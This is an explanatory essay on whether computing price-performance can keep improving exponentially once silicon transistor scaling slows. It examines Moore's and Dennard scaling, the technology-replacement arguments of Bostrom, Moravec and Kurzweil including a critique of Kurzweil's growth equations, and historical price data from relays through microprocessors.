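# Whether computing hardware can keep getting exponentially cheaper after conventional transistor scaling ends

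## What price-performance is and how smaller transistors used to raise it

The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown roughly exponentially for about a century, across several technologies. Since the 1960s, that growth has come from silicon transistors, largely because manufacturers kept making them smaller. Conventional transistor scaling, which means shrinking silicon transistors laid out in a flat layer, now brings smaller gains with each generation, and forecasters disagree over whether anything will replace it.

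### Price-performance and doubling time

Price-performance is computing speed per unit of money. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it in floating-point operations (sums and products of numbers with a fractional part) per second per US dollar, adjusted for inflation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second and costs $25,000 has a price-performance of 40 billion operations per second per dollar.

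Price-performance can rise even if chips get more expensive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did at its 2016 launch, after adjusting for inflation. The GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so it provides about 37 times as much performance per dollar. Epoch AI uses the peak speed from the manufacturer's specification sheet, which real programs can fall well short of, and the price buyers pay for the chip, which leaves out electricity.

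If price-performance grows by a fraction g each year, then after n years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^n. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for n gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 49% a year, Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips since 2023, the doubling time T is 0.693 / 0.399, or about 1.7 years. Replacing ln 2 with ln 100 gives the time for a hundredfold gain, which is 11.5 years at 49% a year, 14.6 years at 37% and 48 years at 10%. Over 20 years, price-performance grows by a factor of about 2,900 at 49% a year but less than 7 at 10%. Solving the formula for g gives g = 2^(1/T) − 1, so a two-year doubling time means growth of 41% a year.

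### Transistors, chips, wafers and nodes

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. Most transistors in modern chips are MOSFETs (metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistors), in which current runs between two terminals, the source and the drain, along a short channel of silicon. A third terminal, the gate, sits over the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. The voltage on the gate turns the current on or off. Four transistors can make a simple logic circuit with two inputs and one output, and enough of those circuits connected together can add and multiply.

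A chip, or integrated circuit, is a set of such circuits on one piece of semiconductor. As IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains, a factory starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etches away the material that the developed pattern leaves bare. It repeats this with other masks and materials, over hundreds of steps. Processing the whole wafer together lets the factory make trillions of transistors in a short time. The wafer is then cut into separate chips. Some chips have defects, and the share without them is called the yield.

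Manufacturers process a whole wafer at a time, so costs are usually calculated per wafer. Cost per transistor is the price of a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. A manufacturer can lower this cost by making wafers more cheaply, spoiling fewer chips, or printing smaller transistors so that more fit on each wafer.

A process node is one generation of manufacturing technology, sold under a label such as 28nm or 2nm. According to Samuel K. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*, the label originally referred to both the gate length (the gap between source and drain) and the half-pitch (half the spacing of the metal wires), which were about equal for a long time. Each generation cut both by about 30%, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many fitted in the same space. In the mid-1990s chipmakers began shrinking the gate faster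 than everything else, and the 130nm node had 70nm gates. By 2011 Intel's 22nm node had 26nm gates and a 40nm half-pitch.

Labels from different companies do not match either. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* reports about 313 million transistors per square millimetre for the 2nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips under contract for most of the leading designers. Intel's competing process reaches about 238 million, and Samsung's about 231 million.

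### Moore's cost curve

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, considered how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip. Adding components at first lowers the cost of each one, because a nearly empty chip needs the same piece of silicon and the same package as a fuller one. But a more complicated chip is more likely to contain a fatal defect, so the cost per component reaches a minimum and then rises as more are added.

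If a chip with n components costs C to make and package, and the yield is Y(n), each working component costs C / (n × Y(n)). For small n the yield hardly changes, so the cost per component falls as 1/n. Suppose that the yield drops off exponentially, as e^(−n/m), where m is a number that grows as the process gets finer and cleaner. (Moore gave no such formula; this is the simplest one that fits his description.) The cost per component is then lowest at n = m, where it is about 2.7 × C/m. A process improvement that doubles m doubles the best number of components per chip and, if C holds steady, halves the minimum cost per component.

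In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on a chip with 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much, so a chip would hold twenty times as many components for twice the cost. The lowest-cost number of components had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason for that to change much for at least ten years, so he predicted 65,000 by 1975. The lithography specialist Chris Mack, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, counts only five data points behind the forecast. Even so, by 1975 Intel, which Moore had since co-founded, was preparing a memory chip with some 32,000 components, within about a factor of two of his prediction.

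Ten years later, Moore analyzed what had driven the trend. Sixteen annual doublings since 1959 came to a factor of about 65,000. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips and a factor of 32 to finer lines. Together these account for a factor of 640, leaving about 100, which he credited to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning mostly that designers had learned to stop wasting space between components. The newest memory chips had almost no idle area left, so he expected at most another factor of four from cleverness. Larger chips and finer lines had together produced only a little over nine doublings in sixteen years, and Moore concluded that the pace would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade. This revised rate is what people usually mean by Moore's law.

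Fitting more transistors on a chip makes each one cheaper only if the cost of a given area of silicon rises more slowly than the number of transistors on it. For decades, according to Mack in IEEE Spectrum, a square centimetre of finished silicon cost about the same, which Moore estimated at a billion dollars an acre. Larger wafers and better yields, which rose from around 20% in the 1970s to between 80% and 90%, helped keep this cost flat. The machines that print the patterns came to cost 100 times as much as they had 35 years earlier, but they also worked 100 times as fast. When the cost per area is flat, halving a transistor's area halves its cost. TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* puts the fall in cost per transistor during this era at 20% to 30% a year, which is consistent with a halving every two years, or 29% a year.

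### Dennard scaling

Cheap transistors are of limited use if the chip overheats when they all run. Doubling the number of transistors in the same area doubles the heat unless each one gives off less. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that decades of adding transistors would have melted the chip if heat per unit area had not been held constant. Moore remarked in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster at the same power per unit area, and in 1974 a group at IBM worked out the rule for achieving this.

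Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, changed three things together. They divided every dimension of the transistor by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate. They divided the voltages by k as well. And they multiplied by k the concentration of dopants, the impurity atoms that set how silicon conducts. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same at every corresponding point, and the small transistor works as a scale model of the large one. The rest follows in a few steps:

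- The current per unit of channel width does not change, and the channel is k times narrower, so the current I falls by k.
- Capacitance C, the charge stored per volt, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls by k² and thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
- The switching delay is the time the current needs to move the stored charge, VC/I. That is (1/k × 1/k) / (1/k), so the delay falls by k.
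- Power per transistor is VI, which falls by k².
- Each transistor takes up k² times less area, so k² times as many fit. Power per unit area is k² × 1/k² = 1, the same as before.

The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical value of k from one generation to the next.

| Quantity | Change after a shrink by k | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions, voltage, current | 1/k | 0.71 |
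| Switching delay | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Energy per switching event | 1/k³ | 0.36 |
| Transistors per unit area | k² | 1.96 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 |

So each generation put about twice as many transistors on the same area of silicon, and each transistor could switch 1.4 times as often, with no increase in total heat. That is k³, or 2.7 times as many switching events per second. If the silicon also cost the same, a dollar bought 2.7 times as much switching. With a new generation every two years, switching per dollar grew 66% a year, doubling in under a year and a half. This is better read as an upper limit on the improvement, because designers still had to find useful work for the extra transistors.

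Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by building transistors at two sizes, with k = 5, and measuring current against voltage. The insulator was 100 nanometres thick in the larger transistors and 20 in the smaller ones. After they rescaled the axes by five, the two sets of curves looked much alike. The main difference was that electrons moved about 10% less freely in the more heavily doped silicon.

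They also found two things that do not scale, wiring and leakage. A wire with every dimension divided by k has k times the resistance and 1/k the capacitance, so a signal takes as long to travel along it as before, while the transistors at either end have become faster. Leakage is the current that still flows below the voltage at which a transistor turns on. It falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, at a rate that depends on temperature and hardly at all on size. Lowering the turn-on voltage therefore lets more current through a transistor that is supposed to be off.

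Leakage matters so much because this kind of scaling depends on lowering the voltage. The National Research Council writes power per unit area as the number of gates times capacitance times clock rate times voltage squared. If transistors shrink and clock rates rise as before but the voltage stays the same, power per unit area rises by k², nearly doubling every generation. Actual processors never followed the ideal very closely. The industry kept supply voltages at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and power densities kept rising even after voltages began to fall.

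### Four meanings of "the end of scaling"

While transistor scaling worked, its benefits arrived together, so there was little reason to distinguish between them. Conte, DeBenedictis and colleagues (2019), in *Thermodynamic Computing*, complain that much of the popular press came to call all of them "Moore's law". Announcements that scaling has ended are similarly ambiguous. They can refer to speed at fixed power, cost per transistor, memory cell size or physical dimensions, and these need not stop improving at the same time. The benefits now differ widely in size. *Defying Moore*, an article on chip economics, estimates that going from 5nm to 3nm cuts a circuit's area by 36% and its delay by 12%, but cuts the cost of a transistor by only 4% and does not reduce power.

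Dennard scaling made chips faster without using more power. Conte and colleagues date its end to 2005, and stress that transistors per dollar kept rising afterwards. Newer manufacturing processes still improve speed or power use. According to TSMC figures reported by Taiwan News, the company's 2nm process, in volume production since late 2025, offers 10% to 15% more speed than its 3nm process at the same power, or 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. Under Dennard scaling, shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 would have given 40% more speed and halved the power per transistor at the same time.

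Cost per transistor stops falling when the price of a square centimetre of finished wafer rises faster than the number of transistors on it, which can happen while transistors are still shrinking. Hutcheson (2025) uses "dead" in this sense in the title *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, though the estimates in *Defying Moore* still show cost per transistor falling slightly as late as 3nm.

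Processors also carry fast memory, SRAM, which typically uses six transistors per bit and can fill a large part of an AI chip. Its cells have recently shrunk less than the logic around them. Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC* reports that density increased by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 between TSMC's 5nm and 3nm processes, while the memory cell shrank by 5% in the first version of 3nm. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) found that the cell in the second version had not shrunk at all from 5nm, staying at 0.021 square micrometres. A 2nm memory design that TSMC presented in 2025 uses a cell of the same size.

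Transistors are further from the size of atoms than their node labels suggest. At the 5nm node, neighbouring gates are 48 nanometres apart and neighbouring wires 36, according to Samuel Moore. The nearer obstacle is lithography, the printing of patterns onto the chip, which at the leading edge uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Paolo Gargini, who chairs an industry roadmap for chip technology, expected in 2020 that lithography would reach its limit around 2029. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC still promises further shrinking in its next process, A14. Even if transistors stopped shrinking, building a second layer of them on top of the first could nearly double the number on a chip.

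## The argument that each exhausted technology is replaced because its successor pays

In the late 1990s, a few writers expected silicon transistors to stop shrinking within ten or twenty years, but expected computing to keep getting exponentially cheaper. Their replacement argument was that computing had already outlived several technologies, and the next one would arrive because whoever built it would make money. Three early versions come from people estimating when a computer would match the processing power of a human brain, so they needed the trend to last for decades.

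### Three early versions

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) put the physical limit of existing silicon technology at about 2007. He did not think this would end the trend, which he proposed to measure by price-performance rather than chip density. The trend had continued through the moves from relays (switches worked by electromagnets) to vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then very dense chips, and he saw no reason for flat silicon chips to be the last in the series. His candidates for the next step included x-ray or extreme ultraviolet lithography, extra layers of circuitry, bigger wafers, gallium arsenide in place of silicon, and large numbers of moderately fast processors working in parallel. Most of these would extend silicon rather than replace it. He expected the computer industry to go on investing huge sums "as long as there is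 a competitive pressure and profits to be made".

The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, described how money revives a stalled technology. In the mid-1970s, chips held about ten thousand components, and their finest details were approaching 3 micrometres, barely more than the wavelength of the light that printed them. Experienced engineers published many warnings that progress would soon end. They also worried about heat, interference between wires, and transistors so small that random variation in the number of impurity atoms would ruin most of them. Manufacturers then switched to shorter wavelengths, implanted impurities more precisely, lowered voltages and improved insulators, and progress sped up. Moravec concluded that "where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way". The fixes had existed in research laboratories for years,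 but engineers busy perfecting the established process had barely noticed them. Once the need became urgent, companies put enormous resources into turning them into products.

He took the same view of a new round of articles in 1996, which warned of problems including factories that cost nearly a billion dollars and electrons tunnelling out of 0.1-micrometre transistors. He complained that the articles ignored devices already being tested in laboratories, such as single-electron transistors and quantum dots. These use the wave behaviour of electrons that disrupts ordinary transistors, and they work better as they shrink. Researchers had mostly run them a few degrees above absolute zero, but he expected them to work at room temperature once they were about 0.01 micrometres across. He also argued that cheaper factories could make the same chips in smaller quantities and at a higher cost, and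 that only fierce price competition made the huge factories necessary. That may show that the industry could survive expensive factories, but it doesn't show that price-performance would keep improving, which requires chips to get cheaper.

The inventor Kurzweil (2001) made the most general claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census, and sorted them into five "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He argued that each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. A new paradigm takes over as the old one flattens, and the S-curves join into one continuing exponential. Since Moore's Law was only the fifth paradigm, he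 concluded that computing could keep improving after it ended. He expected it to end by 2019, though he later cited an Intel forecast of 2022 (Kurzweil, 2006).

Kurzweil thought it was obvious that the sixth paradigm would be circuits built in three dimensions, like the brain. His main example was carbon nanotubes. In a 2002 talk published by Edge, he called the paradigm three-dimensional molecular computing and expected it to arrive "in plenty of time before Moore's Law runs out". He was less sure which device would win. At the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he counted at least twenty candidates and said that nobody could necessarily pick the winner in advance, but that one invariably fitted the need best.

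### The premises

None of the three writers sets the argument out step by step. To get from a run of past replacements to continued exponential growth, it needs five premises:

1. Limits are local. Each one applies to a particular technology, such as the flat silicon transistor, and not to computing in general.
2. Alternatives exist. Some other way of computing avoids the limit, and researchers have at least begun to work on it.
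3. Approaching limits raise the reward for developing an alternative.
4. At least one alternative is ready in time, before the old technology has stood still for long.
5. The successor continues the old rate, so price-performance goes on doubling about as often as before.

The profit motive gives good reason to think that the reward for replacing silicon rises as silicon nears its limits. While silicon improves quickly, a challenger has to compete with chips much better than those on sale when its development began. Suppose a new device takes six years to bring to market. If silicon's price-performance doubles every two years, the device has to be eight times better than the chips on sale when work began just to match silicon at launch. If silicon has slowed to 10% a year, 1.8 times better is enough.

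Replying to the economist Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Moravec gave an example from his own work of how general-purpose computers are a moving target for challengers. In 1992 he tried to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine, a supercomputer with 4,096 tiny processors. He never got more than about 40 million instructions per second out of it, while his desktop workstation managed 20 million. Robotics groups that built cheap special-purpose machines for computer vision had similar trouble, taking about five years to get the hardware and software working. By then, general-purpose computers offered the same power for less. A challenger would have an easier time if general-purpose computers improved more slowly.

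But while a bigger reward can pay for a wider search, it can't make a device physically possible. Whether limits are local and whether alternatives exist depend mostly on physics and materials. In Moravec's story about the 1970s, the profit motive explains why companies adopted the laboratory fixes, but not why those fixes existed. The story is also weaker evidence that money can produce a whole new technology, because companies only had to repair integrated circuits, not replace them.

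Financial reward only partly ensures that a successor arrives on time. If the reward rises only once the old technology falters, serious work on the new one starts late, and computing stalls until that work is done. Kurzweil answers in the Edge talk that people see the end of a paradigm coming, which increases the pressure for research on the next. Moravec describes engineers with less foresight, who published their worries but overlooked the solutions until they badly needed them. They still found the solutions in time, but switching to a new kind of device could take much longer than switching to a shorter wavelength of light.

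The profit motive gives the least support to the premise that the successor continues the old rate. A company makes money if its product beats what its rivals sell, which does not require doubling performance per dollar every two years. If silicon had stopped improving, a better successor that gained only 10% a year could still take over the market. Moravec does offer a reason to expect a fast pace. He writes that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the war, that the industry came to treat this as a given, and that companies that failed to keep up lost business. But those companies lost business to rivals that did keep up, so if every company runs into the same obstacle, none of them loses business by slowing down.

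### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil also offered a mathematical model of why the growth should continue. It has two main variables. V is price-performance, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that

V = C1 × W

W = C2 × ∫ V dt, taken from time 0 to time t

where C1 and C2 are constants. The first equation makes computers better in proportion to knowledge. The second makes knowledge accumulate at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help engineers to design the next ones. Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives

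dW/dt = C2 × V = C1 × C2 × W

Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the amount there already is, like money earning compound interest. The solution is

W = W0 × e^(C1·C2·t)

where W0 is the knowledge at the start. V is a constant times W, so it grows exponentially too, and doubles every ln 2 / (C1 × C2) years. The starting stock matters. Taken literally, Kurzweil's integral begins with no knowledge at all, which would mean no computing power and therefore no new knowledge, forever. His later appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), avoids the problem by writing the model as differential equations and including W0.

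So far the doubling time is constant, but in Kurzweil's data it got shorter. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. To account for this he added N, total spending on computation, which he took to be growing exponentially. New knowledge now depends on the total amount of computing in the world, N × V. If spending grows as e^(kt), then

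dW/dt = a × e^(kt) × W

where a is C1 × C2 times the initial level of spending. The growth rate of W used to be constant. Now it is a × e^(kt), so it rises exponentially along with spending. Dividing by W and integrating gives

W = W0 × exp[(a/k) × (e^(kt) − 1)]

This is a true double exponential, with an exponential inside the exponent. The solution that Kurzweil printed in 2001 is something else:

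V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t)

Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this is the same as Ca × Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). The exponent is quadratic in time, so the growth rate rises linearly rather than exponentially. Kurzweil still called it a double exponential. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) gives the same quadratic form and also calls it a double exponential, although Kurzweil's 2005 appendix has the correct solution.

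The two formulas soon diverge. If price-performance doubled every two years in 1950 and every year in 2000, roughly as in Kurzweil's data, then by 2050 it would double 1.5 times a year under the quadratic exponent, counting time from 1900, and twice a year under the true double exponential. Between 2000 and 2050 the difference adds up to nearly ten doublings, or a factor of about 800 in price-performance.

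Kurzweil's forecasts escaped the mistake, because he made them with a separate formula that he had fitted to the data. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the formula is

log10 S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This one is a true double exponential. Its doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and about eight months in 2050. Under it, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he estimated at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, around 2023. For years from 2000 onwards, he counted the simple operations of a neural network, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculations. He estimated that this change was equal to about six years of progress.

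The fitted formula can also be used to test his explanation for the speed-up. In the model, the growth rate rises in proportion to spending. The fitted growth rate rose by a factor of 3.4 over the century, or about 1.2% a year, so spending on computation should have done the same. The 2005 appendix puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year. If the model were right, the world would have been spending around $300 billion a year on computation in 1905, when that meant mechanical calculators and punched cards. Spending must have grown far faster than the model implies, so each extra dollar must have added much less knowledge than it assumes.

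Kurzweil seems to have dropped his claim that the exponential growth is itself accelerating. In 2001 he stressed that his data did not make a straight line on a logarithmic graph. In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, he said price-performance does make a straight line on such a graph, which means ordinary exponential growth.

Even the ordinary exponential depends on V being exactly proportional to W. Kurzweil called this assumption conservative, because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tried out the multiplying version, in which each addition to knowledge multiplies V, along with several others. The results vary enormously:

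| How V depends on knowledge | What produces new knowledge | How V grows |
|---|---|---|
| V = W | Computers | Exponentially |
| V = W | Computers, with exponentially growing spending | Double exponentially |
| V = e^W | People, at a steady pace | Exponentially |
| V = e^W | Computers | To infinity at a finite date |
| V = W² | People and computers | To infinity at a finite date |
| V = √W | Computers | By the same amount each year |

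The square-root case, which is not Moravec's, uses the same method to show what happens if knowledge has diminishing returns. The table gives an ordinary exponential both when better computers speed up the design of the next ones and when people work at a steady pace with no help from computers. An exponential trend in the data is therefore little evidence for Kurzweil's feedback loop. Moravec thought V = e^W too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Sandberg raises a related problem with Kurzweil's assumption that spending grows at its own fixed rate. If more knowledge led to more spending, as one might expect, the model would also reach infinity at a finite date.

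A bigger problem for the replacement argument is that the model doesn't distinguish between technologies. C1 is a constant, so a given amount of new knowledge improves computers equally whether they use vacuum tubes or microchips. Near a physical limit, engineers might learn a lot but gain little speed, in which case C1 would fall. By keeping C1 constant, Kurzweil assumes that a successor always arrives in time and keeps up the pace, the two premises that most need support.

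### Resources and the fifteen-year horizon

Exponential growth usually ends when a resource runs out. Kurzweil gave the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run short of food and space. He argued that technology, which he regarded as a continuation of biological evolution, draws on two nearly unlimited resources. One is the order it has already built up, such as the design software engineers use to develop the next generation of computers. The other is the "chaos" of its surroundings, meaning human ingenuity and changing markets, which keeps supplying new options. He accepted that matter and energy ultimately limit computing, but did not expect it to approach that limit this century.

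This reasonably answers the worry that engineers will run out of ideas, but it leaves out money, even though growing spending drives the acceleration in Kurzweil's own equations. Bostrom did consider it. When he wrote, a modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion, a new chip took about 400 engineers, and the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development. These figures had been growing, and he warned that progress could slow when funding levelled off, "as it sooner or later will". In Kurzweil's model, level spending would only stop the acceleration, and price-performance would keep growing at whatever rate it had reached. If each extra dollar adds less knowledge than the last, as the spending figures suggest, growth could also slow.

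Bostrom was also the most careful of the three about how far ahead a trend can be trusted. In 1997 he thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about the next fifteen years. Processors might keep getting faster after 2012, but the past trend would no longer be a good reason to expect them to. Forecasters would then have to look directly at what is physically feasible. Because feasibility studies show at best what people could build, not when they will build it, he expected later forecasts to have wider margins of error.

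He still saw no direct reason why the trend should fail after fifteen years, and his own forecast relied on it continuing past 2012. He estimated that supercomputers would be able to simulate a brain neuron by neuron by 2015 if computing power doubled every year, or by 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months.

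## What the earlier changes of technology show

The replacement argument depends on the claim that each earlier technology reached its limits and a profitable successor then replaced it. This claim can be checked because price records go back to the nineteenth century and the machines are well documented.

### A century of prices

The most thorough record is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), in which the economist Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of speed is roughly that of one clerk, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. His costs include running costs and the purchase price, spread over the machine's life.

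No single test suits both an adding machine and a PC, so he linked several together. He rated the early machines on addition time, those from World War II to about 1975 on a formula that also counts memory and word length, and later ones on standard benchmark programs. Errors can build up across linked tests, so a colleague timed a 1.7 GHz Dell on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. In that direct test, the Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a clerk, compared with 410 billion in the linked index, which is close for a comparison across a century.

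The table converts his rates, which are logarithmic, into yearly growth and doubling times.

| Period | Main technologies in the sample | Growth in price-performance per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Hand, mechanical, electromechanical, relays | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–55 | Vacuum tubes | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | Vacuum tubes, transistors | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | Transistors, first microprocessors | 44% | 1.9 years |
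| 1975–85 | Microprocessors, last transistor machines | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | Microprocessors | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 84% | 1.1 years |

Growth before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the best single date for the break is 1944. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. He notes that the gains of the last three decades he studied came from improving one technology, the microprocessor. At the rates in the table, price-performance rose about 240,000-fold between 1945 and 1975, while transistors replaced tubes and integrated circuits replaced transistors. It rose about 12 million-fold between 1975 and 2006 on microprocessors, so most of the recorded growth came from continuing to improve silicon chips.

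The pre-war figures are the weakest part of the data. Of 32 technologies from before 1940, Nordhaus considers the numbers for only 12 reasonably reliable, and estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three. Later prices are for whole computers, which increasingly include things other than computing. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, of which $218 was for the processor. His series therefore probably understates how fast computation itself got cheaper.

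Two early advocates of the replacement argument describe the years before the war differently. Moravec's (1998) graph *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* shows how many million instructions per second $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. By his account, calculators achieved a thousandfold gain in speed over hand methods between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years. Computing per dollar then grew a millionfold by 1980, doubling every two years. Moravec thought performance was doubling every 12 months by the late 1990s.

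Nordhaus estimates that the advance from a skilled clerk to the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s was perhaps tenfold. He also describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo in which a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five events.

Kurzweil's 49 machines show the doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950 that his model had to explain, or about a 10,000-fold improvement over the period. Nordhaus's regression gives about a twelvefold improvement, nearly all of it after 1945. Errors of a factor of three in the early data are too small to explain the difference. Kurzweil describes his machines as "famous", which suggests a biased sample, because people remember the machines that were ahead of their time. Moravec's data have a smaller problem of the same kind. A computer architecture class at New York University supplied the figures for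 1987 to 1994, and his points scatter less in the 1990s. Moravec thinks this is because competition had eliminated the poor performers, but a change in who picked the machines could also have reduced the scatter.

So the "century" of exponential growth may be about eighty years. If so, mechanical and electromechanical calculators, and most of the relay era, were not part of it.

### Exponential, or faster?

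Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether the growth was exponential at all. They used six series on storage, data transmission and computing speed, both with and without cost, and kept only the machines that set a record when they appeared. To each series they fitted the curve

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and the other three letters are constants to be estimated. As λ approaches zero this becomes the ordinary exponential e^(α + βt). For other values, the growth rate is β / [1 + λ(α + βt)], so the doubling time is

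T(t) = (ln 2 / β) × [1 + λ(α + βt)]

If λ is negative, the doubling time falls linearly to zero, at which point performance would be infinite. λ was significantly below zero in all six series. Infinite performance is physically impossible, so the curve must stop fitting before then, and the estimated dates at which it reaches infinity are too uncertain to be meaningful.

A cruder curve, made of two ordinary exponentials joined at a single break, also fit better than the simple exponential in every series, and the data were not enough to determine whether it or the curve with a smoothly shrinking doubling time was right. Kurzweil's double exponential fit slightly less well than either. The choice between the first two matters because a smoothly shrinking doubling time suggests a process that continues whatever the hardware, whereas a single break suggests one exceptional event followed by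 steady progress. Nagy and colleagues decline to interpret their breakpoints as technological revolutions, and they warn that a good fit to past data is an unreliable guide to the future. Because they use record-holders, their series follow the best machines rather than typical ones.

More recent data suggest that the acceleration has not continued. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using standard benchmark scores and the prices of processor chips. Single-task speed began to improve more slowly around 2005. The number of tasks a processor could finish in a given time kept growing at its old pace until about 2015, largely because of extra cores, and then its growth slowed too. They conclude that the cost of computing on these processors has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s. They chose 2005 and 2015 as breakpoints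 in advance, and their sample leans towards high-end servers, so the dates are approximate. Their prices also cover only chips, so their series cannot simply be appended to Nordhaus's.

### Relays to vacuum tubes

To understand why people changed technology, it helps to look at what was wrong with the old devices and who bought the new ones while they were still expensive. Price curves can show when computing got cheaper, but not the reasons for the change.

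| Change | Successor invented | First used in computers | Main early backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays to vacuum tubes | 1906 | Early 1940s | British and US wartime governments |
| Vacuum tubes to transistors | 1947 | 1953–56 | Bell's telephone business, US military |
| Transistors to integrated circuits | 1958–59 | 1961 | US Air Force, NASA |
| Bipolar to CMOS chips | 1963 | 1970s; IBM's large mainframes in 1994 | Mostly commercial buyers |

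A relay has a metal contact that takes a few thousandths of a second to move. This sets a hard limit on speed, but nobody had spent decades improving relay computers before they reached it, so they had little time to follow an S-curve. In Nordhaus's sample, the relay machines date from 1939 to 1944 and the first tube machine from 1942, while the older electromechanical calculators continue until 1950.

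The boundary between relay and vacuum-tube computers was blurred. Kurzweil's example of a relay computer, a British machine called Robinson, already did its counting with vacuum tubes. He also credits Robinson with breaking Enigma, but it was built to attack a different German cipher, Lorenz.

Tubes had been amplifying radio and telephone signals for decades, but people hesitated to build computers with them because they feared that, with thousands in one machine, some would always be burning out. The war made that risk worth taking. Britain built Colossus, which used well over a thousand tubes, to break codes, and the US Army paid nearly half a million dollars for ENIAC, which had about 18,000 and was designed to calculate artillery tables.

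Vacuum tubes were much faster than relays from the start. Just after the war, Bell Labs delivered two relay computers that cost about as much as ENIAC. They took about a second to multiply two numbers, while ENIAC took about three thousandths of a second. The relay machines broke down less often, and the Army laboratory that owned ENIAC also took one of them. Tubes replaced relays because they were so much faster, and they became that fast because governments at war were willing to pay for speed.

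### Vacuum tubes to transistors

The shift away from vacuum tubes seems to match the replacement argument best. According to Kurzweil (2020), in the essay collection *celebrating*, engineers kept shrinking the tubes until smaller ones would no longer hold a vacuum, so a different kind of device replaced them.

The dates suggest that transistors began replacing vacuum tubes in computers while tubes were still improving. Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor in 1947, when electronic computers had barely begun. RCA introduced a new thimble-sized tube, the nuvistor, in 1959, when transistor computers were already on sale. In Nordhaus's figures, price-performance grew almost as fast from 1955 to 1965 as in the decade before, with no sign of a stall.

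Tubes did have serious drawbacks. Each one needed a hot filament, which used power all the time and eventually failed. The computers of SAGE, the US air defence network, had around 50,000 tubes apiece and drew up to three megawatts. A much larger machine would have been very hard to power, cool and keep running. Engineers could see this limit coming, but it had not yet stopped computing from improving.

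AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, had a commercial reason to look for a replacement for relays and tubes, because its telephone exchanges were full of them. But it was a regulated monopoly with secure revenues, and by the early 1950s the military was paying for a large part of its transistor work. Early transistors cost several times as much as tubes, and many were slower or less consistent. They sold first where small size and low power justified the price, in hearing aids and then in portable radios. Bell Labs built TRADIC, one of the first transistor computers, for the Air Force.

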